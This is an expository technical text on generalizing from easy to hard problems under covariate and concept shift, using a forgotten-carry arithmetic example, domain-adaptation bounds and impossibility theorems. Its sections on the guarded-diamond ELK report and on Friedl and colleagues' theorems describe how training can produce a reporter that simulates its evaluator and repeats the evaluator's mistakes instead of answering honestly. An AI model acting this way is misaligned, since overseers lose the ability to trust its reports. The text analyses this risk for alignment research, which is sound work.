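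The experiment by Shoeibi and colleagues tests something slightly different from their definition. They used data from cells with genes disrupted by CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that targets RNA. Nobody had directly measured how well each disruption worked, so they calculated a score for each RNA transcript from its change between day 2 and day 7 in one human cell line. They calculated these scores once and used them as labels everywhere. They then used a simple linear model to predict each score from the transcript's measured abundance.

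The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the scores when it was trained and tested on different transcripts from day 2. The correlation was 0.40 when the model was trained on another cell line's measurements from day 2, but fell to 0.01 when it was trained on measurements from day 2 and tested on measurements from day 7. Each transcript kept its label throughout. The concept shift occurred because the numbers describing each transcript changed, so the same numbers now went with different labels.

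### What the learner receives

A description that leaves something out can produce a concept shift even when the answer to every full problem is fixed. In the forgotten-carry example, let z be "even" if the sum of the two tens digits, a + b, is even, and "odd" otherwise. Suppose that a learner receives z and nothing else:

| z | True answer, easy | True answer, hard | Supervisor's label, easy | Supervisor's label, hard |
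|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | odd | even | even |
| odd | odd | even | odd | odd |

The true answer flips between easy and hard problems, but the supervisor's rule is now "repeat z" for both. The mix of inputs also stays the same, because half of the pairs of tens digits have an even sum at both levels of difficulty. This reverses the usual classification. For this learner, the supervisor's labels do not shift at all, while the truth undergoes concept shift in the strict sense of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, since the labels change and the distribution of inputs does not.

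Now suppose the learner also receives the carry digit c, which is 0 for easy problems and 1 for hard ones. The true answer is z if c = 0 and the opposite of z if c = 1, while the supervisor's label is always z. Both rules stay the same from easy to hard problems, and only the mix of inputs changes. Given z and c, both sets of labels therefore undergo covariate shift, as they do given the full problem.

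If a learner receives only z, more correct labels on easy problems make it worse at hard ones. Before training it can only guess, so it gets about half of the hard sums right. After enough easy examples it repeats z and gets every hard sum wrong. Nguyen and colleagues derive a similar effect for ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of input features. In their simplest setting, the features are equally variable and unrelated to each other. More training data then increases the error if the correct weights keep their overall size but change direction by more than 60 degrees between training and use. In the carry example the direction reverses completely, a change of 180 degrees.

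The sum 37 + 58 has a true answer that anyone with the full problem can work out, even though this learner lacks the digits it needs. A sum with smudged units digits is different because the question itself is incomplete. The true answer is therefore fixed given the full problem, but it may not be fixed given a shorter description.

The same thing happens with real data. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, deliberately leaving out education. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. People with identical records had different chances of being employed in the two states. Using their method, the researchers attributed much of the drop to this difference. When they added education to the records and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, with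 no labels from Maryland, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

### Descriptions that a model learns

A neural network turns each input into an internal description, called a representation, and its last layers work from that. Write φ(x) for the representation of problem x. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show how covariate shift can hold for x and fail for φ(x). For a finite set of problems, the probability of a label given the representation z is

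P(y | z) = Σ P(y | x) P(x) / Σ P(x), where both sums run over the problems with φ(x) = z

Each P(y | x) is the same in training and in use, but P(x) determines how much weight it gets, and P(x) is what covariate shift changes. In the carry example, if a share h of the problems is hard, and easy and hard sums are each drawn uniformly, then

P(true answer is "even" | z = "even") = 1 − h

As with the smudged sum, the probability falls from 1 to 0 as the mix moves from easy problems to hard ones.

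Johansson and colleagues say that the two probabilities agree in general only if φ is invertible, meaning that different problems always get different representations. Tasche shows that this demands too much. The pair (z, c) reduces 10,000 sums to four descriptions and still determines every true answer. A representation only has to be sufficient, which means that the full problem provides no further information about the label:

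P(y | φ(x)) = P(y | x)

Tasche proves that a representation preserves covariate shift for every target distribution covered by the source if and only if the representation is sufficient under the source distribution. The source covers a target if every event with zero probability under the source also has zero probability under the target.

Easy-to-hard training does not meet that condition. On the easy sums the carry digit is always 0, so z alone determines the true answer and counts as sufficient. A developer who tested z on easy data would find nothing missing, however many sums they used. Tasche suggests that the theorem is still useful when the target goes beyond the source, because a representation that fails even on covered targets has a fatal flaw. But z passes this test and still gives the wrong answer on every hard sum.

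One common approach to covariate shift makes such failures more likely. It trains a network to fit the source labels while giving its representations of source and target inputs the same distribution. In the carry example, z satisfies both requirements perfectly. The carry digit distinguishes hard sums from easy ones, so this training favors representations that omit it.

Johansson and colleagues illustrate the problem with points in a square. The correct label is positive when a point's second coordinate is positive. In the source, the two coordinates always have opposite signs, and in the target they always have the same sign. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both. A model that keeps only the first coordinate can fit the source perfectly by answering "positive" when that coordinate is negative, but it will then be wrong about every target point.

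*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) also gives a counterexample in which matching representations and a small source error do not lead to good predictions on the target. In a milder example from *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), the label depends on one coordinate, but the representation keeps a different one that is unrelated to the label. Source and target then look identical, so reweighting the training examples to correct for covariate shift gives them all equal weight, and the error remains.

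Cai and colleagues found that whether a shift is mainly covariate or mainly concept can depend on how a network represents the data. They studied networks that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 or later. They compared two networks on the same images and labels. For the network trained in the ordinary way, most of the drop in accuracy came from covariate shift, a change in the mix of representations. The second network was trained to make the two periods hard to tell apart in its representations. Most of its drop came from concept shift, a change in the labels that went with a given representation, and it was no more accurate on the later images than the first network.

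A language model receives the full text of an arithmetic problem, so the true answer is a fixed function of its input. The true answer may not be a fixed function of the representation that the last layer uses, which affects how a developer can fix errors. If the representation distinguishes 34 + 52 from 37 + 58, correct labels on hard problems can teach the last layer to treat the two sums differently. If both sums have the same representation, the last layer has to give them the same answer, so the developer has to retrain the earlier layers as well.

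## Why easy data cannot tell the two rules apart

The truth and the supervisor's rule agree on every easy sum, so labeled easy sums can't show which rule produced the labels. Even a million of them would be consistent with both possible answers to 37 + 58.

### One dataset, two rules

Let E be a dataset of n easy problems with their labels:

E = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where yᵢ = s(xᵢ) = f*(xᵢ) for every i

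The likelihood of a labeling function f is the probability of getting this dataset if f supplies the labels:

P(E | f) = P_source(x₁) × … × P_source(xₙ) if f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, and 0 otherwise

Both f* and s match every label, so their likelihoods are equal. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after seeing the data are the same as before:

P(f* | E) / P(s | E) = P(f*) / P(s)

Someone who starts out thinking the labels are three times as likely to follow f* as s will still think so after seeing a million easy labels.

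Most training procedures use a loss, a number that measures how badly a model's answers fit the labels. Any loss that depends only on the answers and the labels is equal for f* and s, because the two rules give the same answers on every problem in E. For example, if the loss is the share of labels that a rule gets wrong, it is 0 for both.

The equality matters for what training can produce. A training procedure A takes the labeled data, perhaps a set T of unlabeled problems from the target distribution, and some random numbers r (for instance, to set the network's starting weights), and returns a model:

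h = A(E, T, r)

Suppose a developer wants a model that adds correctly, then decides that a model of the supervisor would be more useful. The labels in E stay the same because the two rules agree on them, T has no labels, and the random numbers r don't depend on the developer's aims. The procedure therefore returns the same model for both purposes. Over many runs with fresh random numbers, the distribution over models is also the same.

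Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones, has the same limitation. On an easy problem, a reward for matching the supervisor equals a reward for being right, whatever answer the model tries. Choosing the easy problems cleverly doesn't help, because the two rules agree on all of them.

Developers usually guard against bad generalization by testing the model on labeled examples held back from training. If those examples are easy, a model that always carries and one that never carries both score 100%. Tuning has the same limitation. A developer might train fifty models with different settings and keep the one that scores best on held-out easy problems, but that whole process is itself a procedure A with E as its input.

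A developer can use one procedure to get f* and another to get s. The developer then has to choose between them using something other than easy labels, such as knowledge of which rule a certain kind of network tends to learn.

### At least half the disagreement

The size of the resulting error depends on how often the two rules disagree in use. For any model h, let err_f*(h) be the share of target problems on which h departs from the truth, and err_s(h) the share on which it departs from the supervisor. On a problem in the disagreement set D, h can match at most one of the two rules, so it adds to at least one of these errors. Averaging over the target distribution gives

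err_f*(h) + err_s(h) ≥ ρ, where ρ = P_target(D)

Two numbers that add up to at least ρ can't both be smaller than ρ/2, so

max(err_f*(h), err_s(h)) ≥ ρ/2

For yes-or-no labels, h matches exactly one rule on each problem in D. Elsewhere the rules agree, so a wrong answer counts against h twice:

err_f*(h) + err_s(h) = ρ + 2 × P_target(x is not in D and h(x) ≠ f*(x))

If the procedure is random, the same inequalities hold for its average errors over many runs. In the forgotten-carry example, where ρ is 1 on hard sums and 0.45 on all sums, one of the two errors must be at least 50% in the first case and at least 22.5% in the second:

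| Model | Hard sums: error against truth | Hard sums: error against supervisor | All sums: error against truth | All sums: error against supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carries | 0% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Never carries | 100% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Right on easy sums, tosses a coin on hard ones | 50% | 50% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Always answers "odd" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The coin-tosser's figures are averages. It reaches the bound exactly, so no argument from easy data alone could raise the bound. It is also bad at addition. A developer who insisted on a guarantee for both purposes would have to give up the chance of a model that gets every sum right.

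*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved a result of this kind well before anyone applied it to AI supervisors. It studied learners that receive labeled training examples and unlabeled examples from the target distribution, and showed that covariate shift, even together with another common assumption, does not guarantee success. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the exact statement. There are source and target distributions such that, for every learner and any number of examples, some labeling function satisfies covariate shift but leaves the learner with a target error of at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2. This happens even though a single rule in the hypothesis class does well on both distributions.

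The carry example gives the same lower bounds of 1/2 on the error and on its probability. On hard sums the two errors always add up to 1, so in every training run at least one of them is at least 1/2. The probability that err_f*(h) is at least 1/2 and the probability that err_s(h) is at least 1/2 therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these probabilities is at least 1/2.

Ben David and colleagues also examined reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the target problems. They found pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data for which reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other. Any technique that changes a model's answers on hard sums but not on easy ones has the same problem. A change from "even" to "odd" that corrects the answer for someone who wants ordinary addition makes it wrong for someone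 who wants the supervisor's answers.

### A lucky bias

The bound of ρ/2 covers two possible tasks, and a developer usually has only one of them in mind, so it does not predict how often a model will be wrong. A learner that is inclined to carry can train on easy sums and get every hard sum right, which makes its error against the truth 0. The bound then implies only that its error against the supervisor is large, which doesn't matter if nobody wants to imitate the supervisor.

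But the same learner would fail if the other rule were the true one. When clerks encrypted messages by hand with pads of random digits, they added each column without carrying, so for them 37 + 58 was 85. If the task is to say whether the tens digit of a clerk's sum is even, s gives the correct answer to all 10,000 problems. The easy labels are the same as before, but a learner inclined to carry gets every hard problem wrong.

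When a model trained on easy sums does well on hard ones, the easy labels can't be the whole explanation. The training procedure must also have favored carrying, perhaps because the model had already been trained on a lot of ordinary arithmetic. Evidence that a procedure has this bias on one task is some reason to expect it on similar tasks, but that evidence has to come from outside the easy data.

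The supervisor's rule is harder to dismiss than most other rules that fit the easy data because it is orderly, like the true rule. It is even a little shorter to write down, since it leaves out the carry. A skeptic could object that any finite dataset fits endlessly many rules, and people still make good predictions. That objection is fair for nearly all of the 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ rules that agree with every easy label on the 10,000 sums, because they assign the hard sums a jumble of answers that no sensible learner would produce.

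### The guarded diamond

The report by Christiano and colleagues on the AI system that guards a diamond applies this argument to a detailed example in which both rules are explicit procedures. They did not invent the training strategy they examine, which *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* had already called "not a novel idea".

The system operates the defenses of the vault that holds the diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera's view so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans are so complicated that a person watching the predicted video can't tell whether the diamond is safe or a thief has swapped it for a convincing fake. If there was a swap, the predictor must somehow represent it to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by training a second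 component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

The first training strategy Christiano and colleagues consider is "generalize from easy questions to hard questions". A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does, and although it may try to tamper with the camera, it does so only in ways that are obvious to them. These people answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns from their answers. The researchers hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that people can't follow. They found this plausible at first sight because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding into human language might be the most natural way to answer.

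They then construct a case in which it could fail. Both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on those that point to it. The predictor's variables might record what is at each position in space, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Two reporters are possible:

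- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It can go through the positions, find the diamond, check which of the person's categories that position belongs to, and answer accordingly.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, including the part of the video that is still a prediction. It then works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that answer.

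When a weak AI runs the vault, a person who watches the video reaches the right conclusion. The two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, therefore give the same answer to every training question, so they have the same training loss. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

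In this report's notation, the human simulator computes s, and the direct translator computes f* as long as the predictor is right about what happened. If the predictor mistakes the fake for the diamond, an honest report of its conclusion will be false, so the direct translator gives access only to the predictor's knowledge.

The human simulator is a plausible rule for the reporter to learn. People produced the labels by watching videos and drawing conclusions, so a reporter that simulates this reproduces the process behind the data. Christiano and colleagues set aside stranger rules that fit the training answers equally well, such as giving the correct answer in every year except 2022 and "banana" in 2022. They expected ordinary regularization, meaning any pressure in training toward simpler models, to exclude those rules, but it is much less clear that it would exclude the human simulator.

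Christiano and colleagues treat research as a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and the other looks for any possible case where it fails, however unlikely. A case where the predictor reasons with a Bayes net counts even if real predictors don't. Their argument therefore shows only that the strategy isn't guaranteed to work, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Later proposals try to make training favor the direct translator, for example by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, as in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, or by making the predictor do some of its computation inside a simulated human, as in *ELK Proposal*.

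### An evaluator who makes no mistakes in training

Friedl and colleagues formalized the argument as a theorem in 2026. In one of their examples, a model learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. Once deployed, the model also faces adversarial code, with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The binary search in Java's standard library had such a fault for about nine years before anyone reported it. The code found the middle of a list by adding two positions, and the sum could overflow once the list had more than about a billion entries. A reviewer reading it during that time would probably have labeled it "correct".

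On the training examples, predicting whether code is correct works as well as predicting what the engineer will say. Friedl and colleagues call a model that does the latter an evaluation simulator. The term includes the human simulator, but the evaluator can also be a test suite or another model.

They describe training in terms of goals. For a problem whose answer the input determines, as with code, the two goals reduce to two ways of scoring an answer y to a problem x:

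U(x, y) = 1 if y = f*(x), and 0 otherwise

Ũ(x, y) = 1 if y = s(x), and 0 otherwise

A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution used in training. Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on each of them. Their impossibility result for honest reporting, Theorem 5.2, makes four assumptions:

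1. The training score is the evaluator's best judgment of the answer.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes on some other distribution.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The evaluator is always right in training, so the environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ. An agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere is therefore also optimal for U in training. It counts as robustly capable there, so by the fourth assumption training may return it. On the adversarial code, this agent repeats the engineer's mistakes.

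The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference, which is that training may return any agent with a perfect training score. An evaluation simulator is one such agent, so training may return it. The theorem assigns no probability to that outcome, and it doesn't apply to a procedure known to favor honest agents. Friedl and colleagues describe a strategy that is not indifferent because it continues training until the agent reaches a certain level of capability, and so never returns one below that level. But this strategy can only separate agents that perform differently in training, and f* and s perform the same.

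In their abstract, they state the result without this assumption, writing that no strategy that depends only on feedback about an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. The words "for all the developers know" in the definition of indifference partly reconcile the two versions. If a training strategy always produced the honest agent but nobody knew this, it would still count as indifferent. Read this way, the theorem limits what developers can be sure of from good behavior in training, and leaves open what the networks will actually do.

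As in the weather example, the evaluator in the formal model makes mistakes because it lacks information, while a real engineer can read all of the code but makes mistakes for lack of skill or time. This difference doesn't affect Theorem 5.2, which depends only on the evaluator being right in training and sometimes wrong elsewhere.

### When a few labels are wrong

So far, every training label has been correct. In practice, the person who sorts the problems will mistake some hard ones for easy ones and include them in the easy set. The supervisor then labels them in the usual way, and the two rules no longer fit the training data equally well.

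Suppose a developer collects 1,000 sums that are supposed to be easy, but three of them carry. One is 37 + 58, which the supervisor labels "even". The rule s fits all 1,000 labels, while f* fits 997. To see how strongly this favors s, allow each label to depart from the underlying rule by accident with probability 1%. The likelihoods of the labels are then

under s: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰

under f*: 0.99⁹⁹⁷ × 0.01³

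The first is 99³ = 970,299 times as large as the second, so three labels out of a thousand have shifted the odds toward the supervisor's rule by that factor. A fourth such label would multiply the factor by another 99.

Errors that follow the supervisor's rule favor s over f*, but accidental slips don't. If the supervisor carelessly writes "odd" for 34 + 52, the label contradicts both rules, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

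Friedl and colleagues call errors of this kind learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely true answer. A supervisor who forgets to carry in a random 60% of hard sums makes learnable mistakes. If the rate is 40%, the mistakes are not learnable, because "odd" is still the most likely label for 37 + 58. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator, because it always gives the best-scoring answer, and the best-scoring answer to a question with a learnable mistake is the evaluator's.

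This theorem doesn't assume indifference, because the simulator now gets a higher training score. It needs other assumptions to show that the agent knows the facts even when it answers incorrectly. The best policy must depend on how the facts are distributed, and the agent's answer must not influence anything else that affects its score. Under these conditions, an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that, in almost all environments, a sufficiently capable agent has an accurate model of the world. Labeling code easily satisfies the second condition, because a label doesn't change the code.

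The theorem is limited in two ways. First, it shows only that the agent copies the evaluator's mistakes on the training distributions. A patchwork rule could do that and still be right elsewhere, for instance by forgetting the carry only in the three sums that slipped into the training data. Second, "robustly capable" means optimal, so a robustly capable agent must copy even a single learnable mistake. Real training often stops short of the lowest possible loss, and regularization may favor a simpler rule that doesn't fit a few of the labels.

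Christiano and colleagues rely on that slack. They argue that a training procedure that preferred the direct translator when the data were perfect would still prefer it if the data contained few enough errors. In the example with three bad labels, a learner that began with odds of ten million to one for f* would still favor it by about ten to one. They call this allowance the margin of error. It disappears if the procedure starts with no preference. According to *a problem and three ideas*, a post from earlier in 2021, the losses of the two policies must then be exactly equal, or training will favor the one that predicts people's answers.

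According to the report on the diamond, if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. If errors are independent, a set of that size has about a 37% chance of containing none at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and about a 90% chance at 1 in 100,000. If training required a billion examples, the rate would have to be around one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues thought might be achievable with enough care.

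The report suggests several ways to do this. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person judges it clearly worse than an alternative, so that quirks of wording don't count against an honest reporter. They could also discard every question on which the person is unsure. That removes doubtful labels, but a supervisor who has never heard of carrying will be sure of a wrong answer to 37 + 58 and will repeat it even after checking twice. For confident errors like this, the report proposes training an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. The critic only has to get the person to withdraw the label, even if they never accept the right answer.

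Another proposal is to look for the damaging labels directly. If the developer has some problems on which the two reporters give different answers, they can estimate which training examples do most to push the model toward the supervisor's answer, even without knowing which answer is right. They can then recheck or discard those examples. In the set of 1,000 sums, a successful search would find the three that carry, and removing them would leave 997 labels that fit both rules equally well.

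## What the learning bounds say under each set of labels

A developer can't tell from the labels on easy problems which rule produced them, but may still want to know how badly a model that fits them could do on harder problems. Learning theorists use bounds for this. These are inequalities that limit a model's error on the target distribution (hard problems) in terms of its error on the source distribution (easy problems) and the distance between the two distributions. The same inequality applies whether error is measured against the true answers or the supervisor's labels. In the best-known bound, the limit is equal in both cases, even though the supervisor's labels stop matching the truth on hard problems.

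### Adding up the two shifts

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound for yes-or-no questions. Let f_source and f_target be the labeling functions for the two distributions, and let err_source(h) and err_target(h) be the shares of problems on which a model h departs from them. Then

err_target(h) ≤ err_source(h) + d₁ + min{P_source(f_source ≠ f_target), P_target(f_source ≠ f_target)}

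The distance d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of problems:

d₁ = 2 × max over sets B of |P_source(B) − P_target(B)|

The last term measures concept shift. It is the average gap between the two labeling functions, taken over either the source or the target, whichever average is smaller.

In the forgotten-carry example, suppose a developer trains a model on the 5,500 easy sums and then uses it on all 10,000. The set that best separates the two distributions is the set of easy sums, which has probability 1 in training and 0.55 in use. So d₁ is 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. Count the easy labels as correct answers, so that f_source is f*. The labels in use can then come from the truth or from the supervisor:

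| | True labels in use | Supervisor's labels in use |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of a model that fits the easy labels | 0 | 0 |
| Distance d₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labeling gap, averaged over easy sums | 0 | 0 |
| Labeling gap, averaged over all sums | 0 | 0.45 |
| Bound on the target error | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The supervisor's labels differ from f* on 45% of the sums, but the minimum is 0, the value from the easy sums.

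The bound contains a minimum because the proof can replace the labels and the problems in either order to get from the source error to the target error. Replacing the labels first adds at most the gap averaged over the source, and replacing the problems then adds at most d₁. The other order uses the gap averaged over the target. Both orders give valid bounds, so we can take the smaller one. In the carry example, replacing the labels first adds nothing, so the step that replaces the problems accounts for the whole disagreement.

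The figure of 0.9 is twice as high as it needs to be. Moving from one distribution to another can change an error rate by at most half of d₁, which is called the total variation distance. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) states a version of the bound that uses this distance and averages the labeling gap over the source alone. This version gives 0.45 under either set of labels. No better bound of this kind is possible here, because a model that has learned s is wrong on 45% of the sums under the true labels, as is a model that has learned f* under the supervisor's labels.

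If the developer uses the model only on sums that require carrying, the total variation distance is 1, so the bound allows any error rate.

### When the learner has fewer rules to choose from

A distance that considers every possible set of problems ignores what the learner can do. Ben-David and colleagues therefore proved a second bound, which depends on the hypothesis class H. It considers only the sets on which two rules in H disagree:

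d_H = 2 × max over h, h′ in H of |P_source(h ≠ h′) − P_target(h ≠ h′)|

They write this divergence as d_HΔH. The labeling gap gives way to the joint error λ, the smallest total error that any single rule in H has on the two distributions:

λ = min over h in H of [err_source(h) + err_target(h)]

For every h in H, the bound is then

err_target(h) ≤ err_source(h) + ½ d_H + λ

The proof compares h with h₀, the rule that attains this minimum. On target problems, h's error rate is at most h₀'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d_H higher on the target than on the source. On the source, h and h₀ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h₀'s error rates on the source and target.

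The result for the carry example depends on which rules the class contains:

| Rules in the class | ½ d_H | λ, true labels | λ, supervisor's labels | Bound, true labels | Bound, supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f* and s | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| f* only | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| s only | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The two rules agree on every easy sum and disagree on 45% of all sums, so d_H is 0.9 when the class contains both. The joint error is 0 under either set of labels, because for each set one of the rules perfectly fits both the easy labels and the labels in use. Adding more rules can't increase d_H, which never exceeds d₁.

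When the class contains only f*, no two rules disagree, so the divergence is 0. f* does not fit the supervisor's labels on sums that carry, so λ is 0.45 for those labels and 0 for the true ones. This is the only row in which the concept shift appears in the bound as a concept shift, which happens only if the learner cannot express the supervisor's rule.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) interprets a large λ as a sign of concept shift or the lack of a shared rule. The table shows that the reverse inference doesn't hold. When the class contains both rules, λ is 0 for the supervisor's labels even though they differ from the true answers on 45% of the sums. λ can also be large when the true labels have not shifted at all, as in the last row. This happens when a network's representation omits the carry digit.

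Classes with a single rule are artificial, since a learner that can only produce f* has nothing to learn. A large language model can presumably express addition both with and without carrying, so the first row is the realistic one.

A developer can estimate the divergence without using any labels, by training a classifier to tell source problems from target problems. The best classifier guesses "target" when a sum carries. It is right about every source sum and wrong about 55% of the target sums, which again gives a divergence of 2 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.9. Estimating the joint error λ, however, takes labels from both distributions, as Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) point out in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*. Most of the bounds listed in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* contain some term that a developer can't estimate from the data usually available. If the supervisor provides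 the missing labels, the developer learns λ for the supervisor's rule. In the last row of the table, that would be a reassuring 0, while λ for the true answers is 0.45.

Germain and colleagues also restate a bound by Yishay Mansour, Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh that can be tighter. It replaces λ with the share of source problems on which the best rules for the source and the target disagree. For f* and s this share is 0, because the source contains only problems on which they agree.

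### Matching each easy problem to a nearby one

The 0.45 in the first table assumes that f_source continues as f* on the hard sums. If it continued as s, the figure would be 0, and the source data don't determine which continuation to use. Chen and Xia avoid such arbitrary terms with their own measure of concept shift, which compares labels on matched pairs of nearby problems.

For labels coded as 0 and 1, with error measured as the absolute difference, their bound is

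err_target(h) ≤ err_source(h) + L × (average distance between matched problems) + (average difference between their labels)

L is the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance. If the distance between two sums is again the total difference between their digits, changing one digit by 1 can flip the answer under either rule, so L is 1 for both. The two units digits add up to 6 on average for easy sums and 9 for all sums, so the average distance in the best matching is 3. The true labels differ in 45% of the matched pairs, while the supervisor's labels never differ. Ignoring a small smoothing term, a model that fits the easy labels has a bound of 3.45 against the true labels and 3 against the supervisor's labels.

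So this bound differs between the two sets of labels, but it is higher for the true answers. Both values are also too high to limit an error rate, which can't exceed 1.

The bound covers numerical predictions and random labels as well as yes-or-no questions. Chen and Xia also provide an algorithm, DataShifts, that estimates both shifts from samples, and they tried it on enzyme data, Colored MNIST and PACS, a collection of pictures in different styles. But the algorithm needs labeled problems from the target, and a developer who has only the supervisor's labels would measure the shift for the supervisor's labeling rule instead of the true one.

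### Assumptions that are not enough

If the divergence and λ are both small, the class-based bound guarantees a small target error for any model with a small source error. Covariate shift plays no part in that guarantee. The impossibility theorems by Ben David and colleagues show that it can't stand in for either of the other two conditions:

- Covariate shift and a small λ do not suffice.
- Covariate shift and a small divergence do not suffice.

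The carry example with both rules in the class illustrates the first. Covariate shift holds and λ is 0 whichever rule is true, but the divergence is 0.9.

For the second theorem, Ben David and colleagues alternate source and target points along a line. Say there are 1,000 of each, with every source point labeled 0 and every target point labeled 1. The class consists of cutoff rules, which output 1 below some number and 0 above it. Any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of source and target points, so the divergence is only 0.002. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point occurs in both distributions. But no cutoff rule does well on both distributions, and λ is 0.999. If the target labels were 0 instead, a learner would receive the same data, so its error rates on the two versions of the task add up to 1.

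They conclude that the covariate shift assumption is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting because it is redundant once the other two assumptions hold. For easy-to-hard training, this means that fixed true answers alone do not justify expecting a model to answer hard problems correctly.

Stronger assumptions help only partly. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even when the distributions are closely related and a small class of rules contains a perfect one for the target, the amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible problems grows. In some settings, though, most of that data can be unlabeled target problems, which are usually much cheaper than labels.

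All of these theorems concern the worst case. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that this gives too much weight to tasks that are hard but rare. Their learner starts with a probability for each possible task, and they average its error over those tasks. The best learner then gives each problem the most probable label given the data. If f* and s are equally probable at the start, the learner can still only guess on sums that carry, and the lowest possible average error over all sums is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, equal to half the disagreement. If f* starts out three times as probable as s, the best learner always carries, and its average error falls to 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125.

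Dong and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by the average uncertainty, in bits, remaining about the target labels. It is 0.45 and about 0.37 in these two cases. They prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's error, but the limit is loose. For even odds, it is about 0.10. Unlike d₁, their measure falls when the learner has good reason to favor one rule from the start.

### Giving some easy problems more weight

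The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting. As *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes it, the developer weights each source example by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions:

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

A problem that is twice as common in use as in training gets twice the weight. If every target problem can also occur in training, the weighted source error equals the target error on average. Johansson and colleagues note that the method does not apply when some target problems cannot occur in training.

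In the carry example, each easy sum has a probability of 1/5,500 in training and 1/10,000 in use, so its weight is 0.55. The hard sums would need an infinite weight, but none appear in the training data. Since all the easy sums have the same weight, weighting doesn't change which rule fits best. A model that has learned s has a weighted error of 0 and a true error of 0.45. If the developer uses the model only on sums that carry, every easy sum has weight 0, so a model has a weighted error of 0 even if it gets them all wrong.

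If the distributions overlap only slightly, the method is valid but unreliable. Suppose one training sum in 1,000 involves a carry, and that these sums have correct labels. Each gets a weight of 0.45/0.001 = 450. A sample of 1,000 sums has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a model that has learned s then appears to make no errors. If the sample contains one such sum, the model's estimated error is 0.45, which is correct. If it contains two, the estimate is 0.9.

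The developer usually has to estimate the weights too. According to *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025), the standard method is highly sensitive to mistakes in these estimates. The paper analyzes a "doubly robust" alternative designed to tolerate such mistakes. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the error of this alternative shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

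Weighting can also magnify the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor has mislabeled three sums that carry in a training set of 1,000, f* disagrees with 0.3% of the labels. But with a weight of 0.45/0.003 = 150 on each of the three, its weighted error rises to 0.45, while the weighted error of s stays at 0. This correctly estimates how often f* would disagree with the supervisor's labels on all 10,000 sums, but it doesn't measure how often f* gives the correct answer.

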